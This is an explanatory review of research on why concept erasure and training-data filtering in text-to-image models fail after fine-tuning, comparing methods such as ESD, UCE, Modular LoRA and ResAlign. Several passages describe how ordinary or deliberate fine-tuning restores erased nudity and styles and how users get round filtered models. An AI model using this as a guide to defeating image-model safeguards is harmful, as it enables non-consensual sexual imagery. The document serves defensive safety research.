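Hidden knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because UCE hides more than most methods and still survives harmless fine-tuning better than most. One possible reason is that harmless pictures don't push the model towards what UCE has hidden. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that after Van Gogh's style had been erased, brief training on pictures in that style brought it back in more than 80 percent of images for five of six erasure methods, including UCE. Those pictures could have taught the model the style afresh, though, so its quick return only suggests that the knowledge was still there.

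### A toy example

A model with just two adjustable numbers is enough to show how harmless pictures could bring suppressed content back. All the values here are invented. The number a is the strength of a feature that nude pictures share with the new training pictures, such as smooth, rounded bodies. The number b is the strength of the new cartoon style. The fine-tuning error is

(a + b − 2)²

In the original model, a was 1. Safety training has cut it to 0.1, and b starts at 0.

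Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves each number in whichever direction reduces the error. The slope is 2(a + b − 2) for both numbers, so they rise by equal amounts and a always stays 0.1 ahead of b. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, training goes like this:

| Step | a (shared feature) | b (new style) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.30 |
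| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| End | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The suppressed feature ends up slightly stronger than it was before safety training, although no unsafe picture was used. Setting a = 0.1 and b = 1.9 would also bring the error to zero while keeping the feature suppressed. But gradient descent raises both a and b because both reduce the error, and the error includes no penalty for changing a.

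If the new pictures didn't involve the shared feature, the error would be (b − 2)², and a would stay at 0.1.

### Does fine-tuning learn the reverse of safety training?

Kim and colleagues infer that fine-tuning partly reverses safety training. When both use LoRA, each is a separate correction to the original weights, so researchers can study their effects separately. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the Pokémon fine-tuning correction from the original model, nudity became less common, even when they prompted the model for it. This suggests that the correction itself pushes towards nudity, opposing the safety correction. Their evidence is sample images, which can't show how large the effect is.

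In a related test, they trained two adapters on the same five pictures of sneakers, one starting from a safety-trained model and the other from the original. When they applied each adapter to the original model, 62 percent of the images were harmful with the first and 32 percent with the second. Since the pictures were the same, the starting point seems to have made the difference. The test covered only one subject, but it is the best evidence for reversal.

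The toy example behaves the same way. Fine-tuning raises a by 0.95 when it starts from the safety-trained model. When it starts from the original model, where a is 1, training ends at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so a rises by only 0.5. The safety-trained model starts with less of the shared feature, so its fine-tuning correction contains more of it.

Undoing safety training probably helps a model draw sneakers because erasure also does some damage to ordinary pictures, so partly undoing it quickly reduces the error on almost anything.

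Kim and colleagues distinguish this relearning from ordinary forgetting. A model forgets when new training overwrites weights that an old skill depended on, as when DreamBooth makes a model worse at drawing other dogs. A LoRA added on top of a safety LoRA can outweigh the safety correction without changing it. The sneaker result also points to relearning. The original model had no safety training to forget, yet the adapter from the safety-trained model made it produce more harmful images than the other adapter did.

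### Why can unsafe images appear before the new style?

Fine-tuning restores suppressed content sooner than it teaches a new style, because the model can still draw that content but has to learn the style from examples. Kim and colleagues saw this in models from which ESD had erased nudity. When these models were fine-tuned on Pokémon images, the share of unsafe outputs rose steeply early on, while the outputs came to resemble the training set more gradually. They suggest that the weights first move back towards their original state and only then adapt to the new style.

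The toy example can produce the same order even though a and b rise at the same speed. Suppose pictures become unsafe once a passes 0.5, but look like the new style only once b passes 0.9. The model is then unsafe from step 2 but doesn't have the style until step 6. Part of the gap in the real experiment could likewise come from how the researchers measured nudity and style. A nudity detector can switch from no to yes as soon as enough skin is visible, while similarity to the training pictures improves gradually.

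He and colleagues saw no such gap in their one example, in which a man became topless as the Naruto style appeared. They point out that a clothed man can also be drawn in that style, so learning it didn't require the model to lose its safety edit.

### Do erased and harmless concepts share features?

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* that an erased concept is easier to relearn when the model keeps related concepts. Their example is skin, which a model still has to draw after its developer erases nudity.

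Aladawi and colleagues come closest to testing this. After erasing golf balls with ESD, they continued the erasure while blocking weight changes that would affect a chosen group of other concepts. This should push the erasure into parts of the model that the other concepts don't use. When the group was other sports balls, golf balls returned in the second stage of fine-tuning instead of the first. When the group was things that look like golf balls, such as pearls, marbles and eggs, golf balls didn't return until the fourth stage. So visual similarity mattered more than belonging to the same category. But this result is for one object, and the choice of group made no difference with the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention.

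Suriyakumar and colleagues approach the question mathematically, using a much simpler model that removes noise by multiplying the picture by a single matrix. They assume that erasure has completely cleared the directions in that matrix that belong to the concept. They then prove that fine-tuning changes the matrix in those directions by at least

2√(1 − α) · √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here α is the share of the picture's signal that remains after noise is added, γ measures the overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the erased ones, and λ is how much the fine-tuning pictures vary in the erased directions.

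For a small overlap of γ = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the change is at least 0.06 when λ is 1 and at least 0.33, about five times as much, when λ is 0.1. When the new pictures hardly vary in an erased direction, they do little to limit changes to the weights in that direction, so even a small overlap can change the weights a lot.

The formula uses the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with the erased ones. If even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, which limits its usefulness for fine-tuning on varied pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues also say they don't know whether the result extends to nonlinear models, which include all real image generators.

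Overlap alone also doesn't explain why UCE's edits last. UCE changes only the cross-attention weights, so its edits might have survived because fine-tuning mostly changed other weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, and still found little re-emergence. They suspect that UCE lasts because it ties a name directly to a more general concept. Fine-tuning on portraits of other celebrities would do little to undo that link.

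### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

He et al. suggest a different kind of sharing, through polysemantic neurons. These are small computing units in the network that each respond to several unrelated concepts. If some neurons that help draw the Naruto style also store traces of nudity, training on Naruto pictures could strengthen both. He et al. don't test this possible explanation.

It fits the long-standing standard view that individual neurons mix concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, says that a single neuron often responds strongly to concepts that people see as unrelated. But a result from language models gives some reason to doubt that this mixing is so widespread. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's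 calculations about as compactly as the features that researchers extract to avoid mixing.

That is only indirect evidence against the suggestion, and image generators could differ. *DUNE* (2026) studied an image encoder, a network that analyses pictures rather than generating them, and found some neurons with a single theme and others with as many as eight. In image generators, Lu and colleagues cite work in which changing a small set of neurons altered a specific concept, and *OrthoEraser* (2026) proposes an erasure method based on coupled neurons. Finding neurons that affect one concept doesn't show how many of them also affect an unrelated one, so this work doesn't settle whether Naruto neurons store nudity.

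The example that prompted the idea also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a neuron with two unrelated functions. He and his colleagues had made the safety edit with UCE, which changes cross-attention in the denoising network. They then fine-tuned with DoRA, which in their setup changed only the text encoder, so the edited weights did not change. The retrained encoder may just have represented the prompt in a way that the edit no longer covered, much as a new word found by textual inversion can bypass UCE.

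### Is the model safe only at one point?

Safety training tests a model at one set of weights, and fine-tuning then changes those weights. Aladawi and colleagues' results show that the test reveals little about how the model will behave after fine-tuning. Three of their models drew golf balls in roughly 5 percent of images after erasure, but during fine-tuning golf balls came back early in one, later in another and never in the third. A developer comparing the three at release would have had no reason to prefer one over the others.

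Narrow safety describes this well, but it doesn't specify which changes to the weights are dangerous. If almost any small change could bring a concept back, random changes would do as much harm as fine-tuning. The random signals that Shi and colleagues added rarely brought a concept back, which suggests that the direction of the change matters. However, those signals altered the model's activity during image generation, and changes to its weights might behave differently.

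### Which observations would separate the explanations?

The most useful experiment would make several changes of the same size to one safety-trained model and compare the results. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | Harmless fine-tuning brings the content out of the safety-trained model, but not out of a model that never learned it |
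| Reversal | Fine-tuning opposes the safety update more strongly when it starts from the safety-trained model than when it starts from the original |
| Shared features | Pictures that look like the suppressed content bring it back, and equally large changes learned from other pictures don't |
| Narrow safety | Random changes to the weights bring the content back about as often as fine-tuning does |

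The test with random changes would take the least compute because it needs no training. If random changes left the model safe but training on Pokémon pictures did not, narrow safety would be a poor explanation on its own, and researchers could concentrate on what the model learns from the pictures. The test of hidden knowledge takes much more compute because it requires training a comparable model from scratch without the content.

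## Does filtering the training data protect adapted models?

Filtering the training data gives adapted models some protection, but fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of it, and anyone with the weights can train the model to produce content its developer filtered out. In practice, filtering helps mainly by making misuse take more work.

### The case for filtering and the case against

Safety training leaves much of the suppressed content in the weights, and later fine-tuning can bring it out. Removing unsafe pictures before training should avoid this problem, because fine-tuning can't recover a concept the model never learned. OpenAI trained a version of its GLIDE model on data without people and couldn't get it to draw a person. But few users want an image generator that can't draw people, so most developers filter more narrowly.

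Narrower filters miss some pictures, especially in collections of billions, and users can fine-tune the model on the kind of pictures that were removed. A model can also produce something absent from its training data by combining things it learned separately. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with handwritten digits. The training set had only thin versions of the digits 0 to 4, but thin and thick versions of 5 to 9, and the model could still draw a thick 4. The researchers had designed the model to encourage this kind of transfer, but ordinary image generators also combine concepts, for example when they draw a cat in a spacesuit.

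### How much does filtering reduce unsafe output?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect by training the same model from scratch on different mixtures of images. Their full collection had about 8 million images, most of them AI-generated, and LlavaGuard, a classifier with nine categories of unsafe content, flagged 1.2 percent of the collection. The researchers removed all flagged images for one model and raised their share to as much as 9.6 percent for others.

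Each model then generated 10,000 images. One thousand of the prompts were harmless, and 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe pictures. The last column of the table gives the result after the researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless pictures:

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
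| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Before fine-tuning, filtering the training data cut unsafe output by 4 percentage points compared with training on the original collection. It made no difference on the harmless prompts, where about 1 percent of each model's images were unsafe.

The exact percentages depend on the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues also checked the images with three other classifiers, and the four rates for the model trained on filtered data ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent. But that model had the lowest rate with all four classifiers, below the models trained on 1.2 and 5 percent.

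The share of unsafe images in the training data affected the model's output more than their number did. A training set of 8 million images with 1.2 percent unsafe and one of 1 million with 9.6 percent unsafe both contain about 96,000 unsafe images. The model trained on the larger set produced 20.6 percent unsafe output, and the one trained on the smaller set produced 26.2 percent. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a larger unsafe share also meant the model saw unsafe images more often. To separate the two effects, the researchers doubled the training time of another model, whose training data was 0.6 percent unsafe. Its unsafe output barely changed.

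Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve, where p is the unsafe percentage of the training data and q the unsafe percentage of the output:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so q is 21.9, slightly above the measured 20.6. If a filter catches nine in ten of those unsafe images, p falls to 0.12, the fraction to about 0.065 and q to 17.3. On this curve, that is almost nine tenths of the reduction in q that a perfect filter would achieve. This is a rough estimate, because the curve comes from only seven models, none of them trained at 0.12 percent, but it suggests that missed images are a smaller problem than they may seem.

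Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content. As the unsafe share of the training data rose from 0 to 9.6 percent, the share of outputs showing nudity rose from 2.7 to 5.1 percent. Hateful images and self-harm showed no consistent trend, perhaps because they depend more on context than on any particular object.

None of the nine categories covers misleading pictures. A training-data filter for them would remove little, because a model can learn to fake an event from ordinary pictures, and personalisation can add a particular person's face.

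### Why does a model trained on filtered data still make unsafe images?

Unsafe images that the filter missed explain part of the 16.6 percent of output that remained unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model on only the images that all four classifiers rated safe, unsafe output fell to 13.6 percent. At least two of the other three classifiers had flagged 1 percent of the images in the original filtered set. The researchers consider this far too little to explain the remaining unsafe output, but it could explain a few percentage points, since their results show that 1.2 percent unsafe images is enough to add 4.

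The unsafe output doesn't seem to come from the AI-generated training pictures either. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered real photographs did worse, with 23.1 percent unsafe output. The researchers trained no model on the unfiltered photographs, so it isn't clear how much filtering helped there.

They also examined the text encoder. Developers usually freeze it, which means that training the image generator doesn't change its weights. Filtering the pictures therefore leaves whatever the encoder has already learned about words for violence or sex. To measure its influence, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model on the same filtered pictures with three different encoders:

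| Text encoder | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| T5-Gemma, used in the main tests | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings | 9.6% |

The choice of encoder thus made a bigger difference than filtering the original collection. But unsafe output didn't fall when the researchers removed, during generation, the direction in T5-Gemma's encoding that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. They conclude that the encoder only partly explains the remaining unsafe output, and that the generator probably builds unsafe pictures out of safe parts. They inferred this by ruling out other causes, and haven't observed the process directly.

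### Does the benefit survive harmless fine-tuning?

In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, fine-tuning removed much of the protection that filtering had provided. They fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all labelled safe. The rate of unsafe output rose for every model. Among the models trained on the full-size sets, it rose most for the one trained on filtered data, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning.

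The researchers describe the benefit of filtering as reduced but not erased, because the gap between the models trained on 0 and 9.6 percent unsafe images narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But developers are more likely to choose between filtered data and data with about 1 percent unsafe images, and there the gap narrowed from 4.0 to 1.3 points. A gap of 1.3 points could be due to chance, because when the researchers trained the filtered model five times with different random starting points, the average rates ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent.

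More of the safer encoder's benefit remained after fine-tuning. In a separate comparison on filtered data, fine-tuning raised the SafeCLIP model's rate from 9.2 to 18.6 percent and the T5-Gemma model's from 15.8 to 24.5 percent, so the SafeCLIP model's rate was still about 6 points lower than the T5-Gemma model's.

These increases suggest that suppressed content doesn't return only because fine-tuning exposes hidden knowledge, since exposure alone should have had little effect on a model trained without unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a model draw everything more realistically, including unsafe things. More realistic drawing can't explain all the earlier results, though, because the cartoons that Kim and colleagues used made nudity more common only in the safety-trained models.

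Training a model on a set of attractive pictures is more like stylisation than personalisation. Teaching it one face from a few photographs might erode the benefit of filtering less, or might erode it more if the user wants to depict that person naked.

### Can users teach a model what the filter removed?

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposal from child-safety groups to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two.

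They define security as a contest. An attacker may adapt the model and then generates pictures until one shows what the attacker wanted. The model is secure against that attacker if

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of attempts that gives a high chance of success. The developer sets t_max to a very long period, such as 20 years. If a company keeps the weights and doesn't let customers adapt the model, t₁ is zero, so filtering has to make Q enormous. For an open-weight model, adaptation should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

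The researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically test this on abuse material, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses, which are harmless but also require the model to combine two concepts. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, and people judged the results.

The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 percent of the pictures of children. In a collection of billions, it would miss millions, although *No Safe Dose* suggests that the remaining share matters more than the number. Filtering made the test pictures only slightly harder to obtain, and fine-tuning largely removed the extra difficulty. Even a perfect filter wouldn't have helped, because when the researchers taught a model a cartoon creature missing from its training data, it drew the creature wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 attempts.

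Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. They acknowledge that glasses are much simpler to add than the content the filter is meant to prevent, so their figures may not carry over to that content. Their filter also differs from the one Black Forest Labs describes, which removes sexual images and known abuse material rather than all images of children. But the result for the cartoon creature should worry any developer who releases weights, because it doesn't depend on which concept the filter removes.

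### What does filtering cost?

How much filtering degrades a model depends on how much data the developer removes. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality after removing 1.2 percent of their images. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, one model trained after all images of children were removed had more difficulty drawing playgrounds and drew older-looking women when asked for a mother.

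Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested the effect of removing much more of the training data. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and treated the 131 dog-related categories as safe and the other 869 as forbidden. A model trained only on the safe pictures produced less varied dogs than one trained on everything. The forbidden pictures contained useful information about light, shape and composition.

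They propose training on all the pictures while storing forbidden concepts in a separate branch of the network. For a photograph of a rifle on sand, that branch learns from the words "an assault rifle", while another learns from a description of a dark object on sand. The developer removes the forbidden branch before anyone uses the model. In the ImageNet test, the remaining model almost never drew a forbidden category. It drew the requested dog correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a model trained only on safe data.

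If a developer released such a model without the forbidden branch, users could not switch that branch back on. However, the design deliberately keeps features that safe and unsafe pictures share. Several researchers suspect that these features help suppressed content return. If they do, fine-tuning might rebuild what the developer removed.

### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after filtering adult content from the training data. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to stop people from generating either images of children or pornography, because allowing both was too dangerous. Many users called the filtering censorship. According to The Decoder, Mostaque answered that they could fine-tune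 the model on adult images themselves.

Users also complained that they could no longer imitate particular artists as easily, which Mostaque attributed to the new text encoder, not to filtering. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1, two weeks after the first release.

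Version 2.0 could still generate nudity, as Gandikota and colleagues also found. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 2.1 handled explicitly sexual prompts better than version 1.5 but still generated nude women when a prompt named certain artistic styles, which is a particular concern for stylisation. Filtering for sexual content also did little to prevent other harms. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, version 2.0 gave inappropriate results 44 percent of the time on prompts likely to produce hateful images.

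Even so, people made far fewer sexual models from version 2. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found 37,075 sexual models on Civitai based on version 1 and only 186 based on version 2. They treat this as evidence that filtering works. But version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios they report imply about 76,000 other models based on version 1 and about 930 based on version 2. Sexual models fell from about a third of the total to about a sixth, a much smaller drop than the raw counts suggest.

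The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. Mostaque had told users how to get around the filter, but it was easier to keep using version 1.

### Which video models do people adapt for abuse?

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ten popular families of open-weight video models. They compared each family's share of sexual material with its share of other material on Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. They single out four families as disproportionately used for sexual content: Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video.

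The evidence is strongest for Wan 2.x. It accounted for 62 percent of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, compared with 41 percent of the other models there, and it was the only family over-represented in all three of the researchers' counts. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video were over-represented in one count each. The researchers used sexual content in general as a stand-in for pictures made without consent, because they couldn't count those directly.

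Most of the developers had published little about their training data. Six of the ten technical reports don't mention filtering it for sexual content, and the other four cover the subject in less than a paragraph. None describes testing the model after fine-tuning. The researchers single out four model families, and the reports for three of them don't mention filtering.

Wan 2.x is the exception. Alibaba wrote that it had scored and filtered all the training data for inappropriate content, but gave no details and didn't reply to the researchers' questions. Without more information from Alibaba, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too lenient or users trained the removed content back in.

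### Does making misuse harder count as protection?

Under Creţu and colleagues' standard, a filter that someone can undo in an hour offers no security. This standard is appropriate for the offenders they have in mind, who already break the law, share tools and may be willing to wait days for a result.

Kamachee and colleagues consider a broader group, including the many teenagers who make sexual deepfakes of classmates. They argue that small obstacles stop many people. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find copies. EU law similarly doesn't require safeguards to withstand every possible attack.

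The piracy comparison has a weakness, because a teenager who would never fine-tune a model can download an adapter from someone who did. Filtering therefore protects against casual misuse only while such adapters are hard to find, which depends on whether hosts detect and remove them.

How much filtering helps also depends on which other models are available. Stability AI made version 2 harder to misuse, but people could still download version 1, so the filter may have shifted misuse to version 1 more than it reduced the number of people misusing either model. A filter on a new model should do more good when the model is clearly better than any unfiltered alternative, because people who want to misuse it must then either do the extra work or settle for worse pictures.

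## Can safety training be made to survive fine-tuning?

Developers can make safety training survive harmless fine-tuning much better than it usually does, at least in Stable Diffusion models. In one set of tests, the most effective defence kept sexual images below 7 percent, compared with 10 to 33 percent for five earlier methods. Defences are much less effective against someone who deliberately trains a model on the suppressed content, and one stops working if the person running the adapted model leaves out a file.

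### Keeping the safety update separate

Kim and colleagues found signs that an adapter trained on a safety-trained model partly learns the reverse of the safety update. Their remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two updates apart during training:

1. The developer stores the safety training as a LoRA, ΔW_safe, and leaves the base weights W₀ as they were.
2. Whoever adapts the model takes ΔW_safe off and trains the new style on W₀ alone, which gives the update ΔW_ft*.
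3. To make pictures, they add both updates to the base weights:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft*

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also ends with two updates added to W₀, but it trains the second with ΔW_safe in place, so the second can learn to cancel ΔW_safe. The asterisk marks an update trained without ΔW_safe, which therefore could not learn to cancel it. In the toy example with one shared visual feature, this order of training would leave the feature at 0.6 instead of 1.05.

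Kim and colleagues tested Modular LoRA on the same three sets of cartoons that had weakened ESD and SDD. The table shows the percentage of images with exposed body parts:

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru | Average after, Modular LoRA | Average after, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 29.1 |

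The model with SDD was safer after fine-tuning than before it, on all three sets. Modular LoRA also kept Van Gogh's style suppressed, with an average score of 0.165 after fine-tuning compared with 0.171 before. (Ordinary LoRA let the score rise to 0.199.)

Modular LoRA did less well on harmful content in general. A classifier flagged 41.4 percent of images as inappropriate before fine-tuning, 48.7 percent after fine-tuning with Modular LoRA, and 66.6 percent after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA. The rate with Modular LoRA was still high mostly because ESD had never suppressed this content well, and Modular LoRA can only preserve what the safety training achieved.

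The method seems to have very little effect on how well personalisation works. In DreamBooth tests, pictures matched their subject about as well with Modular LoRA as with full fine-tuning (0.735 and 0.731 on a similarity score).

Step 3 is the weak point because someone has to put ΔW_safe back. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can do this on its own servers, and Kim and colleagues had such companies in mind.

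The developer of an open-weight model would have to publish W₀ without safety training and trust users to add the safety file, which they could leave out as easily as an image checker.

Kim and colleagues call their method an "intermediate solution", which seems fair. They also tested it only on harmless or mildly suggestive pictures. An adapter trained on explicit pictures would probably add content that the safety update was never trained to offset.

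### Training a model to withstand later changes

Li and colleagues propose ResAlign, a method that puts the protection into the released weights, so people who adapt the model don't have to do anything differently.

ResAlign adds a third term to the usual two-part objective of safety training:

H(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights that the developer will release and θ_FT for the weights after somebody has fine-tuned them.

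- H(θ) is the harmful loss. It equals minus the model's noise-estimating error on sexual pictures, so it falls as the model gets worse at drawing them.
- R(θ) measures how far the model's noise estimates for ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's.
- The bracket is the amount of harmful ability that fine-tuning would restore.
- α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

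An example with invented numbers shows what the bracket does. Suppose two candidate models draw ordinary pictures equally well. Model A has a harmful loss of −1.0, which fine-tuning would raise to −0.4. Model B has a harmful loss of −0.9, which fine-tuning would raise to −0.8. A is better under the usual objective because its loss is lower. With β set to 1, A scores −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4 and B scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so B is better under ResAlign.

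The difficulty is that θ_FT comes out of many small training steps. To improve θ, the developer needs to know how a change at the start would alter the weights at the end, and following it through every step takes too much memory. Li and colleagues replace the whole process with one problem, based on what mathematicians call a Moreau envelope:

θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises F(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

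F is the error on the new pictures. The second part penalises moving away from the starting weights, and a larger γ weakens the penalty. The idea is that people usually fine-tune briefly, so the weights fit the new pictures reasonably well without moving far from where they started.

With this formula, the developer needs only the end point to calculate the effect of a different start. In a model with a single weight, where h is the curvature of F, moving the start by 1 moves the end by 1/(1 + γh), which is a quarter when γ = 1 and h = 3. A real model has too many weights to calculate this exactly, so Li and colleagues approximate it in five rounds of calculation.

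The developer also can't know what pictures or software people will use, so ResAlign simulates many kinds of fine-tuning. In each round it draws several random combinations of pictures and settings, including the learning rate, the number of steps, and whether to use full fine-tuning or LoRA. It then adjusts the released weights using the average result.

Most of the benefit came from varying the pictures used in the simulated fine-tuning. Without any simulation, 22.7 percent of images were sexual after fine-tuning on a test set. Simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning reduced this only to 18.3 percent. Varying the pictures reduced it to 3.2 percent, and varying the settings as well reduced it to 1.9 percent.

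Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the method works. For small random changes to the weights, they show that the third term favours "flat" regions, where such changes hardly affect harmful ability. This fits the idea that ordinary safety training protects a model only at one setting of its weights. But fine-tuning isn't random, and they present the argument as a rough explanation. The poor result from a single fixed simulation suggests that the directions the simulations cover matter a lot.

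### How well does ResAlign hold up?

Li and colleagues compared ResAlign with five safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One was trained with ESD, one with SafeGen, which trains the model to blur sexual images, and one with AdvUnlearn, which extends ESD to withstand prompts designed to bypass it. The other two were trained with versions of a defence that Pan, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*.

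They fine-tuned each model on pictures of people and artistic styles from a collection called DreamBench++, and separately on 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection made by Stable Diffusion users. They then generated images from prompts likely to give sexual results and counted those in which NudeNet found sexual content. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
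|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Pan and colleagues, noise version | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| Pan and colleagues, latent version | 18.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

The original model's rate was 36.0 percent, so SafeGen had lost nearly all of its effect after fine-tuning on either dataset. AdvUnlearn was the safest of the earlier methods before fine-tuning, but it was less safe than ESD after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

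The size of ResAlign's lead depends partly on how safety is measured. With a different classifier and different prompts, 5.5 percent of its images were unsafe after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 8.2 percent for ESD, a much smaller gap than in the table.

Some of the advantage also comes from how harshly ResAlign suppresses sexual content. Because H rewards the model for failing at sexual pictures, the model often produces distorted, mosaic-like images for sexual prompts and related ones. When Li and colleagues replaced H with ESD's gentler target, the rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning, and 8.2 and 11.8 percent after LoRA training on the two sets. The simulation still seems to help, but a developer who wants sensible pictures for borderline prompts should expect rates closer to these than to those of the standard version.

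ResAlign was very effective in tests of personalisation. Li and colleagues adapted the original model and the ResAlign model in four ways, and measured both the share of sexual images and how closely the new pictures resembled the training pictures:

| Adaptation | Sexual images, original | Sexual images, ResAlign | Resemblance, original | Resemblance, ResAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth on a dog | 36.5% | 0.2% | 0.953 | 0.947 |
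| Custom Diffusion on paintings | 34.2% | 0.1% | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| LoRA on Pokémon | 32.7% | 0.3% | 0.654 | 0.651 |
| SVDiff on faces | 32.4% | 0.5% | 0.611 | 0.583 |

ResAlign's simulations did not include Custom Diffusion or SVDiff, two other personalisation methods, so its protection extends somewhat beyond the cases it simulated. The faces looked slightly less like their subjects, which may matter to people who want a portrait of a friend. The comparison leaves out ESD and the other earlier methods, so it can't show how much of the protection in these four cases is unique to ResAlign.

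The simulations ran for at most 30 training steps, but the rate of sexual images also stayed low in a test of 500 steps. Li and colleagues then applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion. After LoRA training on the two sets, between 3.1 and 8.7 percent of the images these models generated were sexual. Applying the method took about an hour on one data-centre GPU, so cost shouldn't deter a company that has just trained a large model.

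### Blocking changes in chosen directions

In April 2026, Aladawi and colleagues adapted a method called Projected Gradient Unlearning to image generators. The developer applies it before release, to a model from which an erasure method has already removed a concept:

1. The developer chooses harmless things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls. They run prompts for these through the model and record the signals that enter each layer.
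2. For each layer, they find the main directions in which those signals vary, keeping enough directions to account for a chosen share of the variation. A matrix P picks out the part of any weight change that lies along these directions.
3. They train the model a little more, continuing the erasure in the case of ESD, and subtract that part from every proposed change g:

g′ = g − gP

Suppose a layer has two weights, the only blocked direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a training step would change the weights by (1, 2). The part of that change along the blocked direction has length 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, so it is the vector (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to the blocked direction. The layer therefore responds to pearls and eggs exactly as before, and the extra erasure has to come from changes in other directions.

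The mathematics doesn't support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that this guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. P restricts only the developer's own extra training. A user's training software doesn't contain P, so it can change the weights in any direction, including the blocked ones. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could apply P to its customers' training too, but Aladawi and colleagues didn't test that. No developer could enforce P on a downloaded model, where any protection has to come from the weights produced by the developer's extra training.

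The results are mixed. Aladawi and colleagues used their ten-stage fine-tuning test, in which a concept can count as having returned only once a classifier recognises it in at least 30 percent of images. These are the four cases in which the concept had returned without the extra training or had never gone away:

| Concept and erasure method | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD without cross-attention | Returned in stage 6, peak 71.4% | Didn't return, peak 28.6% |
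| Golf balls, ESD without cross-attention | Returned in stage 1, peak 75.0% | Returned in stage 4, peak 40.0% |
| Golf balls, ESD on cross-attention only | Returned in stage 4, peak 55.0% | Returned in stage 4 |
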